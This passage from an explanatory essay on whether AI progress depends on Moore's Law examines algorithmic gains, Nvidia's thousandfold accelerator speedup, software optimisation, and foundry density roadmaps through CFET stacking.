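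| Language models, central estimate | 8 months | 33,000-fold |
| Language models, slow end of the range | 14 months | 380-fold |
| Object recognition | 16 months | 180-fold |
| Moore's Law, for comparison | 24 months | 32-fold |

These rates vary greatly, but even the slowest is faster than Moore's Law. If they are accurate, an end to hardware progress would remove the smaller source of growth.

There are good reasons not to take these estimates at face value. They all come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year and used it to try out ideas. Ho and colleagues also found that the growth in computing had improved language models more than better algorithms had.

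In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that part of what looks like progress in algorithms depends on having more hardware. Earlier work had put the gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. When Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models and added published estimates for others, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computing used.

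This is the best evidence for Wozniak's fourth step, and it concerns a discovery he did not mention. Some of the gains in the table would stop if total computing power stopped growing. The end of Moore's Law would not be enough by itself to stop them, because it affects only the chips.

### Results on hard reasoning problems

Researchers can directly test the conclusion that computers won't become smarter than people, at least for particular kinds of thinking. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school pupils, who must write full proofs. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of them and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

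A year later both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported that experimental models had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, scoring 35 points, enough for gold. The models read the problems in ordinary English and worked within the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours each. Chips improved far too little in those twelve months to explain the difference, so most of it must have come from better methods and from using more chips.

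These results count against the prediction attributed to Wozniak in 2016. The models outperformed most of the contestants, who are far better at such problems than nearly everyone else. The results don't show that a machine is smarter than people in general, because Olympiad problems are short, have definite answers and don't require the solver to choose the question.

### Intuition and initiative

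That last limitation leads to Wozniak's second claim, which he has repeated far more often. In the Business Insider interview, he introduced it with the words "when machines can out think humans". He argues that even a machine that thinks better than people would lack intuition and would not decide for itself what to do. Neither faster processors nor the end of Moore's Law would change this.

Wozniak uses "intuition" for several abilities, and machines have acquired some of them. Current AI models can usually tell a photograph of a dog from a photograph of a poster of a dog, his example in 2018. He made a bolder prediction about driving in a Bloomberg interview shortly before Uber and Lyft went public in 2019. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Talks Zuckerberg, Bitcoin and AI*, he said a self-driving car would not match even "the dumbest human driver" because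 it could not cope with unfamiliar signs and obstacles. Waymo has carried paying passengers around Phoenix without a driver since 2020, so he was wrong that no car would manage without a human at the wheel. But he was right that unfamiliar situations are hard, since Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has prepared and can get advice from remote staff.

In the same interview he said that AI had never sat down and asked, "What should I do next?" Programs known as AI agents now do something close to this. A programmer gives the agent a goal, and it chooses a first step, checks the result and decides what to try next. Choosing steps towards a goal therefore no longer separates people from machines. Wozniak reasonably complains that the results are unreliable, though reliability can improve. In a talk at Lehigh University, reported in LehighValleyNews's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak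 talks tech history, AI future*, he said that a programmer friend's AI assistant sometimes handled a small job and sometimes got it wrong, and that correcting it took about as much effort as doing the work.

Wozniak's position is much stronger on goals, which a person still supplies. Solving Olympiad problems does not show that a machine wants to solve them, or that it would take up mathematics unasked. The child in his dog example also needs far fewer pictures than the machine, and a high score on a reasoning test does not change that.

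Wozniak argued in 2026 that people don't understand the brain well enough to replace it. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a similar argument against Kurzweil in 2011. Wozniak's argument assumes that engineers must understand a mind before they can build something that matches it. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample within one narrow field. Its designers gave it the rules of Go without working out how masters think, and it improved by playing against itself.

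Wozniak's favourite joke is that engineers have already found out how to make a brain, and that it takes nine months. He told it in 2018 and was still telling it in 2026. It works poorly as an argument, because parents make brains without understanding how they work.

His argument is stronger when he says that a machine "hasn't lived a human life", as Gizmodo quotes him, and so misses nuances in how people speak. No reasoning test measures that kind of understanding, and an AI system could surpass people at mathematics or engineering without it. But if understanding people requires having lived as one, a computer would fall short however fast its chips became, whether or not Moore's Law had ended.

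## How AI chips kept getting faster, 2012 to 2024

Wozniak's argument assumed that processors would stop getting faster once transistors stopped shrinking. Ordinary processors did improve more slowly, but chips for neural networks became much faster. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, calculated in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that the company's best chip had become about a thousand times faster at running neural networks in ten years. He attributed a factor of only 2.5 to better manufacturing. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that computing can improve in other ways when shrinking slows, but designers can't repeat most of the steps that produced the gain.

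### Why neural networks suit a GPU

A neural network's work consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs $x_j$ by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j.$$

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs about 16.8 million multiplications. None of them depends on the result of another, so thousands of simple arithmetic units can work on them at the same time.

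Networks usually process many inputs together, which turns the calculation into multiplying one matrix by another. Two matrices with $n$ rows and $n$ columns contain $2n^2$ numbers, but multiplying them takes $n^3$ multiplications, so the chip uses each number $n$ times. Reusing numbers saves energy because fetching data takes far more energy than calculating with it. On chips made with an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one such number from memory outside the chip takes 640, according to figures Dally took from his colleague Mark Horowitz.

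Engineers designed the graphics processing unit, or GPU, to compute the colours of the pixels on a screen, which involves many similar calculations that don't depend on each other. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, compares a typical GPU with a CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. The GPU's clock ran at about a third of the CPU's speed, but the GPU did about 100 times as many calculations per cycle, so it did about 33 times as many per second. That is close to the 35-fold speedup that Nvidia claimed in 2017 for running AlexNet on a GPU.

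A CPU uses much of its circuitry to predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. This helps with programs in which each step depends on the last. A GPU doesn't make these predictions, and it takes at least six times as many clock cycles as a CPU to get data from even its nearest memory. It is slower than a CPU on work that programmers can't split into parallel tasks.

### The thousandfold gain

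Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second. Its H100, the newest chip in Dally's 2023 talk, could perform about 4,000 trillion. Dally split the gain into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | ×16 | ×32 |
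| More complex instructions | ×12.5 | ×12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | ×2.5 | ×3 |
| Skipping zeros | ×2 | ×2 |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | – | ×2 |
| Product | ×1,000 | ×4,800 |

On these figures, better manufacturing accounted for 1.3 of the ten doublings in speed up to the H100. The other factors alone would have made the H100 400 times as fast as the earlier chip. Between the two chips, Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to 16, then 7, then 5. Together, these three moves brought less than the 2.8-fold gain in performance per watt that one generation used to bring under Dennard scaling.

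But Dally's accounting probably gives manufacturing too little credit. In a talk in Singapore, he said he had measured its share as performance per watt (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*). Smaller transistors also let designers fit more arithmetic units on a chip. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors, compared with 7 billion on the K20X. Without smaller transistors, Nvidia would have had much less room for the new circuits that handle short numbers and complex instructions.

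The gain can be split differently using independent data. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 AI accelerators and finds that the H100 is about 30 times faster with 8-bit whole numbers than with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its ordinary speed is therefore about 66 trillion operations per second, or 17 times that of the K20X. Skipping zeros doubles the 8-bit speed, so the total gain is again about a thousandfold (17 × 30 × 2). The factor of 17 includes everything that also speeds up ordinary arithmetic, such as having more transistors and using roughly three times as much power. It accounts for about four of the ten doublings, so smaller transistors contributed between 1.3 and four, and most of the gain came from other sources on either estimate.

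All these figures are peak speeds. Epoch AI estimates that training a neural network uses between 20 and 70 percent of the peak. Memory has also fallen behind. The rate at which accelerators can read it has doubled only about every four years, which is less than a sixfold increase in ten years. Slow memory matters most when a language model writes an answer for a single user. As Dally explained in Singapore, the chip has to read every weight in the model for each new token (a word or part of a word) and uses each weight only once per token. The arithmetic units therefore spend most of their time waiting for data.

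### What designers have left to gain

Shorter numbers take less energy to multiply because binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper, where each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other. The energy therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Horowitz's figures fit this rule well. Multiplying 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying 8-bit ones takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as much.

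Researchers had found that neural networks were often just as accurate with less precise numbers. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, so Nvidia needed two techniques to use them. Most weights lie close to zero, with a few far away. If the 16 values have to cover the whole range, most of them fall where there are hardly any weights. Nvidia instead replaces the outliers with the largest value it still represents, which leaves more values for the weights near zero. It also gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so that each group uses the full range. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits.

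Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. Dally counted the step from 8 bits to 4 as only a doubling of speed. If each of the last two halvings also doubled speed, chips would become four times faster. He told his Singapore audience that formats could go well below four bits, and that some codes store a symbol in less than one bit on average. Such codes would save memory, but the chip would have to decode the numbers before multiplying them. Training also often needs more precision than running a finished model, so it may not benefit from the shortest formats.

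More complex instructions offer even less room for further savings. Before each calculation, a GPU has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules. In 2012 it did this for a single multiplication and addition that took 1.5 picojoules, so about 95 percent of the energy went on preparation. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds the result to a third. It performs 128 operations using 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 for preparation. Including preparation, the energy per operation fell from about 16 picojoules to 1.1. Dally put this overhead at about 11 percent in current GPUs, so removing it entirely would save only about a tenth of the energy.

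Skipping zeros may double speed once or twice more. Many weights in a trained network are so close to zero that programmers can remove, or "prune", them without losing accuracy. StatNano (2023) quotes Dally as saying that half or more of the neurons in some networks can be removed this way. Scattered gaps disrupt the regular pattern that makes a GPU fast, so Nvidia's hardware requires two zeros in every group of four weights. Programmers then train the network a little more to make up for the pruning. Keeping only one weight in four could double the speed again, but these gains apply only to pruned models.

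In 2024 Dally expected better number formats, pruning and data movement to make hardware about ten times more efficient. That equals a little over three years of progress at the past pace of one doubling a year. An experimental Nvidia chip shows that the estimate is reasonable. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. But it did so with 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and at its lowest voltage, where transistors switch slowly. A product that ran this way would need much more silicon to reach the same speed.

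Dally said in 2026 that "some of the easy things have been mined", though he still saw room for several more doublings. He also expected a further factor of 10 to 100 from more efficient models, a gain that would come from algorithms rather than chips.

### Joining two dies

The B200 gets a factor of two from its size. A die, the piece of silicon cut from a wafer to make a chip, can be no larger than the field the printing machine prints at one time. The standard field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and the H100's die takes up about 814 of them, so Nvidia had almost no room to make a single die larger.

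The B200 consists of two dies, each nearly the maximum size, side by side in one package. A link between them carries 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for programs to treat the pair as one GPU. Joining dies also avoids some of the losses that Moore worried about in 1965. If 60 percent of full-size dies work, only 36 percent of dies twice that size would work, because both halves would have to be free of flaws. A manufacturer that tests the full-size dies first and joins only good ones can still use 60 percent of them.

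Putting two dies in one GPU doubles the silicon and uses more power, so it does little to improve compute per dollar. Dally admitted that Nvidia had "kind of cheated" by counting two dies as one GPU, and said the 5,000-fold gain was really 2,500-fold. At 8 bits, the B200 performs 10,000 trillion operations per second, compared with the H100's 4,000 trillion. Each of the B200's two dies therefore performs 5,000 trillion, only 25 percent more than the H100. Nearly all the rest of the advertised fivefold gain came from adding the second die and shortening the numbers from 8 bits to 4.

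According to Dally, the computation needed to train a leading AI model grew about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024. He attributes a factor of 5,000 to faster chips and the remaining 2,000 to running many GPUs in parallel. The contribution from running GPUs in parallel must be larger than that, because his 5,000 counts 4-bit arithmetic with zeros skipped, which few developers used for training in those years.

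### Faster programs on the same chip

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argued that after Moore's Law, performance gains would have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. Their title reverses that of the physicist Richard Feynman's lecture on making things smaller, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*. In an IEEE Spectrum article, *Software engineering can save us from the end of Moore's law*, the same researchers explained why programs had become so wasteful. Faster chips had always sped up slow code, so programmers took shortcuts to save their own time.

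Their best-known example multiplies two large matrices. In the version that one of them, Tao Schardl (2023), taught at MIT, each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the computer stays the same throughout.

| Program | Running time in seconds | Speedup over the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C, a language closer to the hardware | 1,156 | 18 |
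| C, reading the numbers in a better order | 178 | 118 |
| With the compiler's optimisations switched on | 55 | 385 |
| Using all the cores | 3.0 | 6,921 |
| Splitting the matrices into blocks | 1.3 | 16,197 |
| Using instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.39 | 53,292 |

The running time falls from almost six hours to less than half a second, a 53,000-fold gain. That is nearly 16 doublings, or more than 30 years of progress at Moore's pace. But this gain is available only once. The last version already reaches about 42 percent of the computer's peak speed, so rewriting could make the same method at most about 2.4 times faster on that machine. Starting from Python also makes the gain look larger. Measured from the first C program, it is about 3,000-fold.

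AI developers already had most of this gain, because they multiply matrices with software libraries that specialists have tuned for years. They still benefit from further tuning when new hardware arrives. Dally reported that better software made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times faster in standard training tests than it was in its first results. Programs that few people use are more likely to stay slow, because hiring an expert to rewrite them costs more than the time saved is worth. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that gains from software will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Shrinking transistors, by contrast, sped up nearly every program without anyone having to rewrite it.

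### Who gains from specialised chips

Thompson and Spanuth found the same unevenness in hardware. Companies could have built special-purpose chips decades earlier, but this was rarely profitable while CPUs were improving quickly. A chip twice as fast as a CPU loses its lead in about 21 months if CPUs improve by 48 percent a year, their peak rate. At 8 percent a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, the lead lasts nine years.

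Designing a specialised chip and preparing it for production on the latest process cost about $80 million in 2018. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* estimates how many chips a buyer needs to spread that cost over.

| Advantage over a CPU | Chips needed when CPUs improve by 48% a year | Chips needed when they improve by 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | 83,000 | 15,000 |
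| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The slowdown of CPUs helped cause the boom in AI accelerators. It made specialized chips worth designing just when companies wanted huge amounts of neural network computation, which suited such chips.

Other users stay in what Thompson and Spanuth call the slow lane. Databases benefit little because their calculations don't suit specialised chips. A scientist with a rare calculation can't place an order for 15,000 chips, and thousands of small users who could place one together have no easy way to organise it. Cloud companies can help by buying the chips and renting them out.

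Thompson and Spanuth also feared a vicious circle. As the biggest customers leave, CPU makers earn less, invest less and improve their products more slowly, which drives away more customers. The circle is weaker in manufacturing, because the same factories can make both AI accelerators and CPUs, so buyers of accelerators help pay for new processes that CPU makers also use. But the new circuits for short numbers and matrices don't speed up a database, so Nvidia's thousandfold gain is a poor measure of progress in computing as a whole.

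This narrowness is a smaller problem than it looks for Kurzweil's forecasts about machine intelligence. They depend on cheap computing power for whatever calculations intelligence requires, and today's AI systems run on matrix multiplication. But his law covers computing in general, where the record since 2012 is much weaker.

### Huang, Gelsinger and Keller

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has often said that Moore's Law is over. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes him at a 2018 conference, where he described Moore's Law as a tenfold gain every five years. He said his GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in that time, and announced a "new law". IEEE Spectrum named it Huang's Law, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's own blog. Tenfold in five years is a doubling every 18 months, so Huang was using the popular version of Moore's Law,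 which concerns performance. The 25-fold figure also included any gains from better software.

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that Moore's Law was dead. They had asked about the high prices of Nvidia's new graphics cards, and he answered that chips no longer doubled in performance every year and a half for the same price.

Within days Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, declared Moore's Law alive and well. He was counting transistors, and he expected the number in a single package to grow from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030, doubling every 2.4 years. By the end of 2023 he said doubling was actually taking closer to three years. A package can contain many dies, so Intel could reach a trillion partly by joining more of them, without making transistors smaller or cheaper.

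The chip designer Jim Keller, who had worked at Apple and AMD before joining Intel, gave two definitions of Moore's Law in AI Podcast's *Moore's Law is Not Dead (Jim Keller)*. His working rule was that computer performance doubles every two or three years. For transistors, he gave a "shrink factor" of 0.6 every two years, which means a circuit shrinks to 60 percent of its area in that time and density doubles about every 2.7 years.

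| Speaker | Verdict | Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, 2018 | Overtaken by GPUs | Speed of applications | 18 months |
| Huang, 2022 | Dead | Performance for a given price | 18 months |
| Gelsinger, 2022 | Alive | Transistors per package | 2.4 years |
| Keller | Alive | Transistor density | 2.7 years |

Huang and Gelsinger could both be right, because the number of transistors in a package can keep doubling while each transistor costs as much as before. Both also had products to sell. Huang was defending his prices and promoting clever design, while Gelsinger was asking investors to pay for new factories.

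Keller's claim is the most relevant to the dispute between Wozniak and Kurzweil, because he expected transistors themselves to keep shrinking for another 10 to 20 years. He described progress as thousands of innovations, each with diminishing returns, that together produce an exponential curve. An expert in one of them sees it levelling off and concludes that progress as a whole is ending. This is Kurzweil's argument about paradigms applied within a single paradigm, and it explains well why so many forecasts of the end of Moore's Law failed.

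Keller also had some engineering evidence. He had asked for a plan to shrink transistors 100-fold, and after two weeks his colleagues had found ways to shrink them 50-fold. At his pace of 2.7 years per doubling, that would allow about 15 more years of progress. His estimate of how far physics would let transistors shrink was less careful. He said a transistor measured about 1,000 atoms in each direction and could shrink to 10, making it a million times smaller. That is the reduction in volume, but only area matters on a chip with one layer of transistors. Gates in Intel's 14-nanometre process were 70 nanometres apart, or about 300 atoms. Shrinking that distance to 10 atoms in both directions would multiply the density by 900, which is about ten doublings instead of the twenty implied by his estimate.

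## Transistor density in 2025 and 2026

Transistors are still shrinking, but much more slowly than Keller expected. Under his rule, density would double every 2.7 years. At the rate implied by TSMC's figures for its next major process, doubling would take eight to nine years. New processes still make chips noticeably more efficient, mainly because manufacturers have changed the shape of the transistor and the way power reaches it.

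### Gate-all-around transistors

A finFET's gate covers three sides of the channel. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of a few thin horizontal silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* explains that this gives the gate better control, so less current leaks and manufacturers can make the transistor smaller without losing performance. They can also set its threshold voltage more precisely. Designers can adjust how much current the transistor carries by changing the width of the sheets, whereas in a finFET they can only add or remove whole fins.

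TSMC first used nanosheet transistors in its N2 process. It promised that N2 would use 25 to 30 percent less power than the earlier N3E at the same speed, or run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power. Density rose by only 15 percent, whereas it doubled with each generation under Dennard scaling.

### Power from the back of the chip

An ordinary chip has all its wiring on top of the transistors, in 15 or more layers that carry both power and signals. The lowest wires are the thinnest, and their resistance reduces the voltage that reaches the transistors. A processor that uses 1,000 watts at 0.7 volts draws more than 1,400 amperes. At that current, a resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm would lower the voltage by about 70 millivolts, a tenth of the supply.

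Backside power delivery avoids the crowded layers by putting thick power wires behind the transistors. To make room for them, the manufacturer turns the wafer over and grinds away most of the silicon. TSMC will introduce this with its A16 process. In *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！*, the Japanese columnist 大原 (2026) describes how the new contacts reach the transistors from directly underneath. TSMC promises 8 to 10 percent more speed at the same power, or 15 to 20 percent less power at the same speed. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering a chip's supply voltage by 8 to 11 percent would save as much power. Recovering lost voltage could therefore explain most of the gain.

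Density rises by only 7 to 10 percent, so 大原 thinks TSMC has left the signal wiring mostly unchanged. The method also raises the cost of making the chip. When Intel tried it on an existing process, the number of metal layers rose from 15 to 18, but TSMC's diagrams show no increase for A16.

### The manufacturers' schedules

Only TSMC, Intel and Samsung can make the most advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. All three began producing "2-nanometre" chips in 2025. The A in newer names such as A14 stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 means "1.4 nanometres". Both kinds of name are labels rather than physical measurements.

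| Process | Volume production | Density gain | Power from the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | Late 2025 | 15% over N3E | No |
| TSMC A16 | 2027 | 7–10% over N2P | Yes |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | 20–25% over N2 | No |
| TSMC A13 | 2029 | 6% over A14 | No |
| TSMC A12 | 2029 | Not stated | Yes |
| Intel 18A | Late 2025 | 30% over Intel 3 | Yes |
| Intel 14A | About 2028 | 30% over 18A | Yes |
| Samsung SF2 | 2025 | Not stated | No |
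| Samsung SF1.4 | 2027, reportedly now 2029 | Not stated | No |

TSMC started N2 production at two factories at once, which Tom's Hardware calls rare and attributes to demand for AI chips. TSMC offers versions of its processes with and without backside power because data-centre customers will pay for the feature, while it may cost too much for phones. A12, for example, is A14 with backside power added.

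Intel chose to introduce the new transistor and backside power together, which was riskier. It cancelled the first process that combined them, 20A, in late 2024. Production of 18A began in November 2025 on development lines in Oregon, not in the Arizona factory meant for large volumes. For 14A, Intel plans to use new extreme-ultraviolet machines with a wider aperture, years before its rivals.

Samsung adopted gate-all-around transistors in 2022, three years before its competitors, but so many of the chips failed that few customers used them. Samsung's fastest chips still use finFETs. The company planned its 1.4-nanometre process for 2027, but *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041*, a German blog post from 2026, reports that Samsung has postponed it to 2029.

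### How long density now takes to double

In November 2026 TSMC told chip designers that A14 would be about 25 percent denser than N2P, an improved version of N2, as reported by Schilling, in *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*. The number of such steps needed for a doubling is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.25} \approx 3.1.$$

N2P is about as dense as N2, so the density gain at A14 takes 2.5 to 3 years, counted from N2's start in late 2025 to A14's in the second half of 2028. At that pace, density doubles in roughly eight to nine years. Other announced steps give similar results.

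| Step | Density gain | Years between | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3E to N2 | 15% | 2 | 10 years |
| N2 to A14, November figure | 25% | 2.5–3 | 8–9 years |
| N2 to A14, whole chip | 20% | 2.5–3 | 10–11 years |
| A14 to A13 | 6% | 1 | 12 years |
| Intel 18A to 14A | 30% | 2.5–3 | 7–8 years |

At a doubling time of 8.5 years, density grows 2.3-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold at Moore's two-year pace. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, density rose by about 50 percent a year between 1998 and 2010, which is a doubling about every 20 months. Growth has slowed because each new process node brings a smaller increase than before and the nodes come further apart. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) also lists the growing time between nodes among its evidence on Moore's Law.

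A13 is a small but useful step from A14. TSMC shrinks the whole A14 pattern by 3 percent in each direction, which saves 6 percent of the area. In a second column on TSMC's plans, *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露!*, 大原 (2026) calculated the effect on a die of 20 by 30 millimetres. A wafer would hold 98 dies instead of 93, and 57 would work instead of 53. The number of working chips would rise by 7.5 percent, slightly more than the density, because a smaller die is also less likely to contain a flaw.

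### Memory on the chip

Besides logic circuits, processors carry a lot of SRAM, a fast memory that usually uses six transistors to store each bit and has been harder to shrink than logic. Schilling puts the gain in its density at 28 percent for A14, after gains of only 6 and 11 percent in the two generations before. The three gains compound to about 50 percent, which would have taken 14 months at the old pace of Moore's Law.

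Sources disagree on which TSMC process ends the stagnation in memory cell size. In 2024 Tom's Hardware reported that N2 would shrink the cell from 0.021 square micrometres to 0.0175. But Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026) lists the cell at 0.021 in N5, N3 and N2, and forecasts a drop below 0.017 only with A14.

The later account fits TSMC's November figures better. A cell of 0.0175 square micrometres would have raised N2's memory density by 20 percent, well above either of the earlier gains, but a 28 percent density gain starting from 0.021 would give a cell of 0.0164, just below 0.017. TSMC could still have gained 6 or 11 percent without smaller cells, by shrinking the surrounding circuits that read and write the bits. Intel's 18A also has a cell of 0.021 square micrometres, the same size TSMC already offered in 2020.

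### The limits of the manufacturers' figures

All these density figures come from companies that want to sell the process. The figures for A14 also differ between reports of the same workshop. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reports gains of 22 and 23 percent, while Schilling reports 25. A gain of 22 percent instead of 25 would lengthen the doubling time by only about a year.

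What the percentage refers to matters more. TSMC's whole-chip figures describe a model chip that is half logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analogue circuits, such as those that connect the processor to the outside. If logic becomes 23 percent denser, SRAM 28 percent denser and the analogue part doesn't shrink at all, the model chip takes up

$$\frac{0.5}{1.23}+\frac{0.3}{1.28}+0.2 \approx 0.84$$

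of its former area. That is a density gain of 19 percent, close to the 20 percent TSMC has quoted for whole chips. Eight to nine years is therefore the favourable estimate, and a chip with many analogue circuits will do worse.

Outsiders can't easily check the claims in advance, since TSMC has not published the transistor dimensions of N2 or A16. Products also tend to be less dense than the process allows, because designers use larger transistors where they need speed. Process names can mislead too. Tom's Hardware notes that Samsung's SF2 may be an earlier 3-nanometre process under a new name.

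### Transistors per processor and per package

Measurements of finished chips avoid some of these problems. Jonathan Koomey, who has long studied the energy use of computers, has worked with colleagues at MIT on a database of processors. Koomey (2026) published the first results in October in *What's next for computing?* and wrote that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing". His graph shows the average number of transistors on a CPU for each year from 1975 to 2025, with one line fitted to the whole period and another showing a doubling every two years.

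Koomey's averages describe typical processors, so they depend less on a few exceptional machines than Moore's and Kurzweil's charts do. But one line fitted to fifty years gives only an average rate. If growth slowed over that period, the current rate is lower than that average.

Other researchers may not be able to check the data yet. The project's website, MIT CSAIL's *MIT PROCESSOR DB*, gave a launch date of late 2024 or early 2025 but still read "coming soon" at the end of August 2026. Koomey announced that the official release would be at a supercomputing conference in November 2026, but no report has confirmed it.

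Transistor counts in individual product lines are consistent with his conclusion. Apple's M1 processor had 16 billion transistors in 2020 and its M4 had 28 billion in 2024, a rate of doubling about every 4.3 years. That is slower than Moore's Law but faster than the growth in TSMC's transistor density, because Apple also made the chips larger.

The growth rate differs greatly depending on whether transistors are counted per package or per die. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors, while the B100 of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined dies, according to a list on Surf Wiki. Per package, that is a doubling time of 17 months, shorter than the two years Moore projected in 1975. Per die, the number rose only from 80 to 104 billion, a doubling time of more than five years. Apple's M3 Ultra also uses two dies to reach 184 billion.

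There is no clear upper limit to this kind of growth. In 2020 Cerebras sold an entire uncut wafer as a single processor with 2.6 trillion transistors. Gelsinger's goal of a trillion transistors per package by 2030 was therefore modest if any amount of silicon counts. But Moore's original concern was the cost of each transistor, and joining more dies does little to reduce it.

### Stacking transistors

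Further gains in density will increasingly have to come from building upwards. Imec, a Belgian research centre where competing companies develop future processes together, publishes the best-known long-range plan. TSMC, Intel, Samsung, Nvidia, AMD and the machine maker ASML contributed to the 2026 version, according to the Taiwanese news report *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動* from 聯合新聞網.

Neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart in today's 2-nanometre processes, down from 70 in Intel's 14-nanometre process. Imec expects the distance to fall to 45 nanometres with A14 and 42 with A10 around 2030, then stay the same for about five years. Forty-two nanometres is some 180 silicon atoms, so horizontal shrinking nearly stops long before a transistor is a few atoms across, because the gate, the contacts and the insulation between them all need room. Imec's plan does not include Keller's idea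 of shrinking the distance to ten atoms.

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform an operation such as AND. A cell's area is proportional to the gate spacing times the cell's height, so with the spacing fixed, a cell can shrink only if its height is reduced. Each cell contains two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which switch on at opposite gate voltages and now sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other.

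| Node | Year in the mid-2026 plan | Gate spacing | Cell height | Cell area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 100% |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 65% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 47% |

Cell areas calculated from the spacings and heights in *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041* halve between A10 and A3, which takes seven or eight years. Even if everything goes to plan, stacking will therefore keep density growing at about today's pace, not return it to the old pace. Intel's experiments are consistent with this. They shrank logic circuits by 30 to 50 percent, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, and even a 50 percent reduction only doubles density once.

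Today's gate-all-around transistors can continue to A10, according to imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, and imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* places the first CFETs at A7. Imec had planned an intermediate design, the forksheet, in which an insulating wall lets neighbouring transistors sit closer together. Its drawback, which imec acknowledges in *The near-term logic technology roadmap*, is that the gate again covers only three sides of the channel. 大原 observes that the newer plans of both imec and TSMC appear to omit the forksheet.

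The years come from reports of imec's presentations, and they have changed repeatedly.

| Version | First CFET | A3 ("0.3 nm") | A2 ("0.2 nm") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | 2035 | – |
| Spring 2026 | 2034, at A7 | 2040 | 2043 |
| Mid-2026 | 2033, at A7 | 2038 | 2041 |
| November 2026 | 2036, at A5 | – | – |

Press reports that give 2040 therefore most likely describe a different version from those that give 2038. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* points out that imec had shown 2035 for A3 only about a year earlier. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, now expects commercial CFETs only in 2036. If that is right, the first CFETs slipped by three years within about six months, so the dates for the 2040s deserve little trust.

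CFETs work in the laboratory. TSMC has built a ring oscillator, a loop of switches used to test speed, from about 1,000 transistors, but a leading processor has tens of billions. IBM has shown a stacked design that it hopes to produce in five years at the earliest. No company has announced a date for mass production of CFETs.

Huawei is already selling phones with a different kind of stacking, which folds a chip's logic circuits into layers but leaves the transistors unchanged. 凤凰网 reports that this raised the density of its Kirin 9050 Pro by 53.5 percent, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. That figure is not quite comparable with TSMC's, because each square millimetre of a stacked chip contains more than one layer of manufactured silicon. Kurzweil correctly predicted in 2001 that computing would move into the third dimension, but he expected the move to keep growth accelerating,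 whereas imec's plan for logic offers one doubling in seven or eight years.

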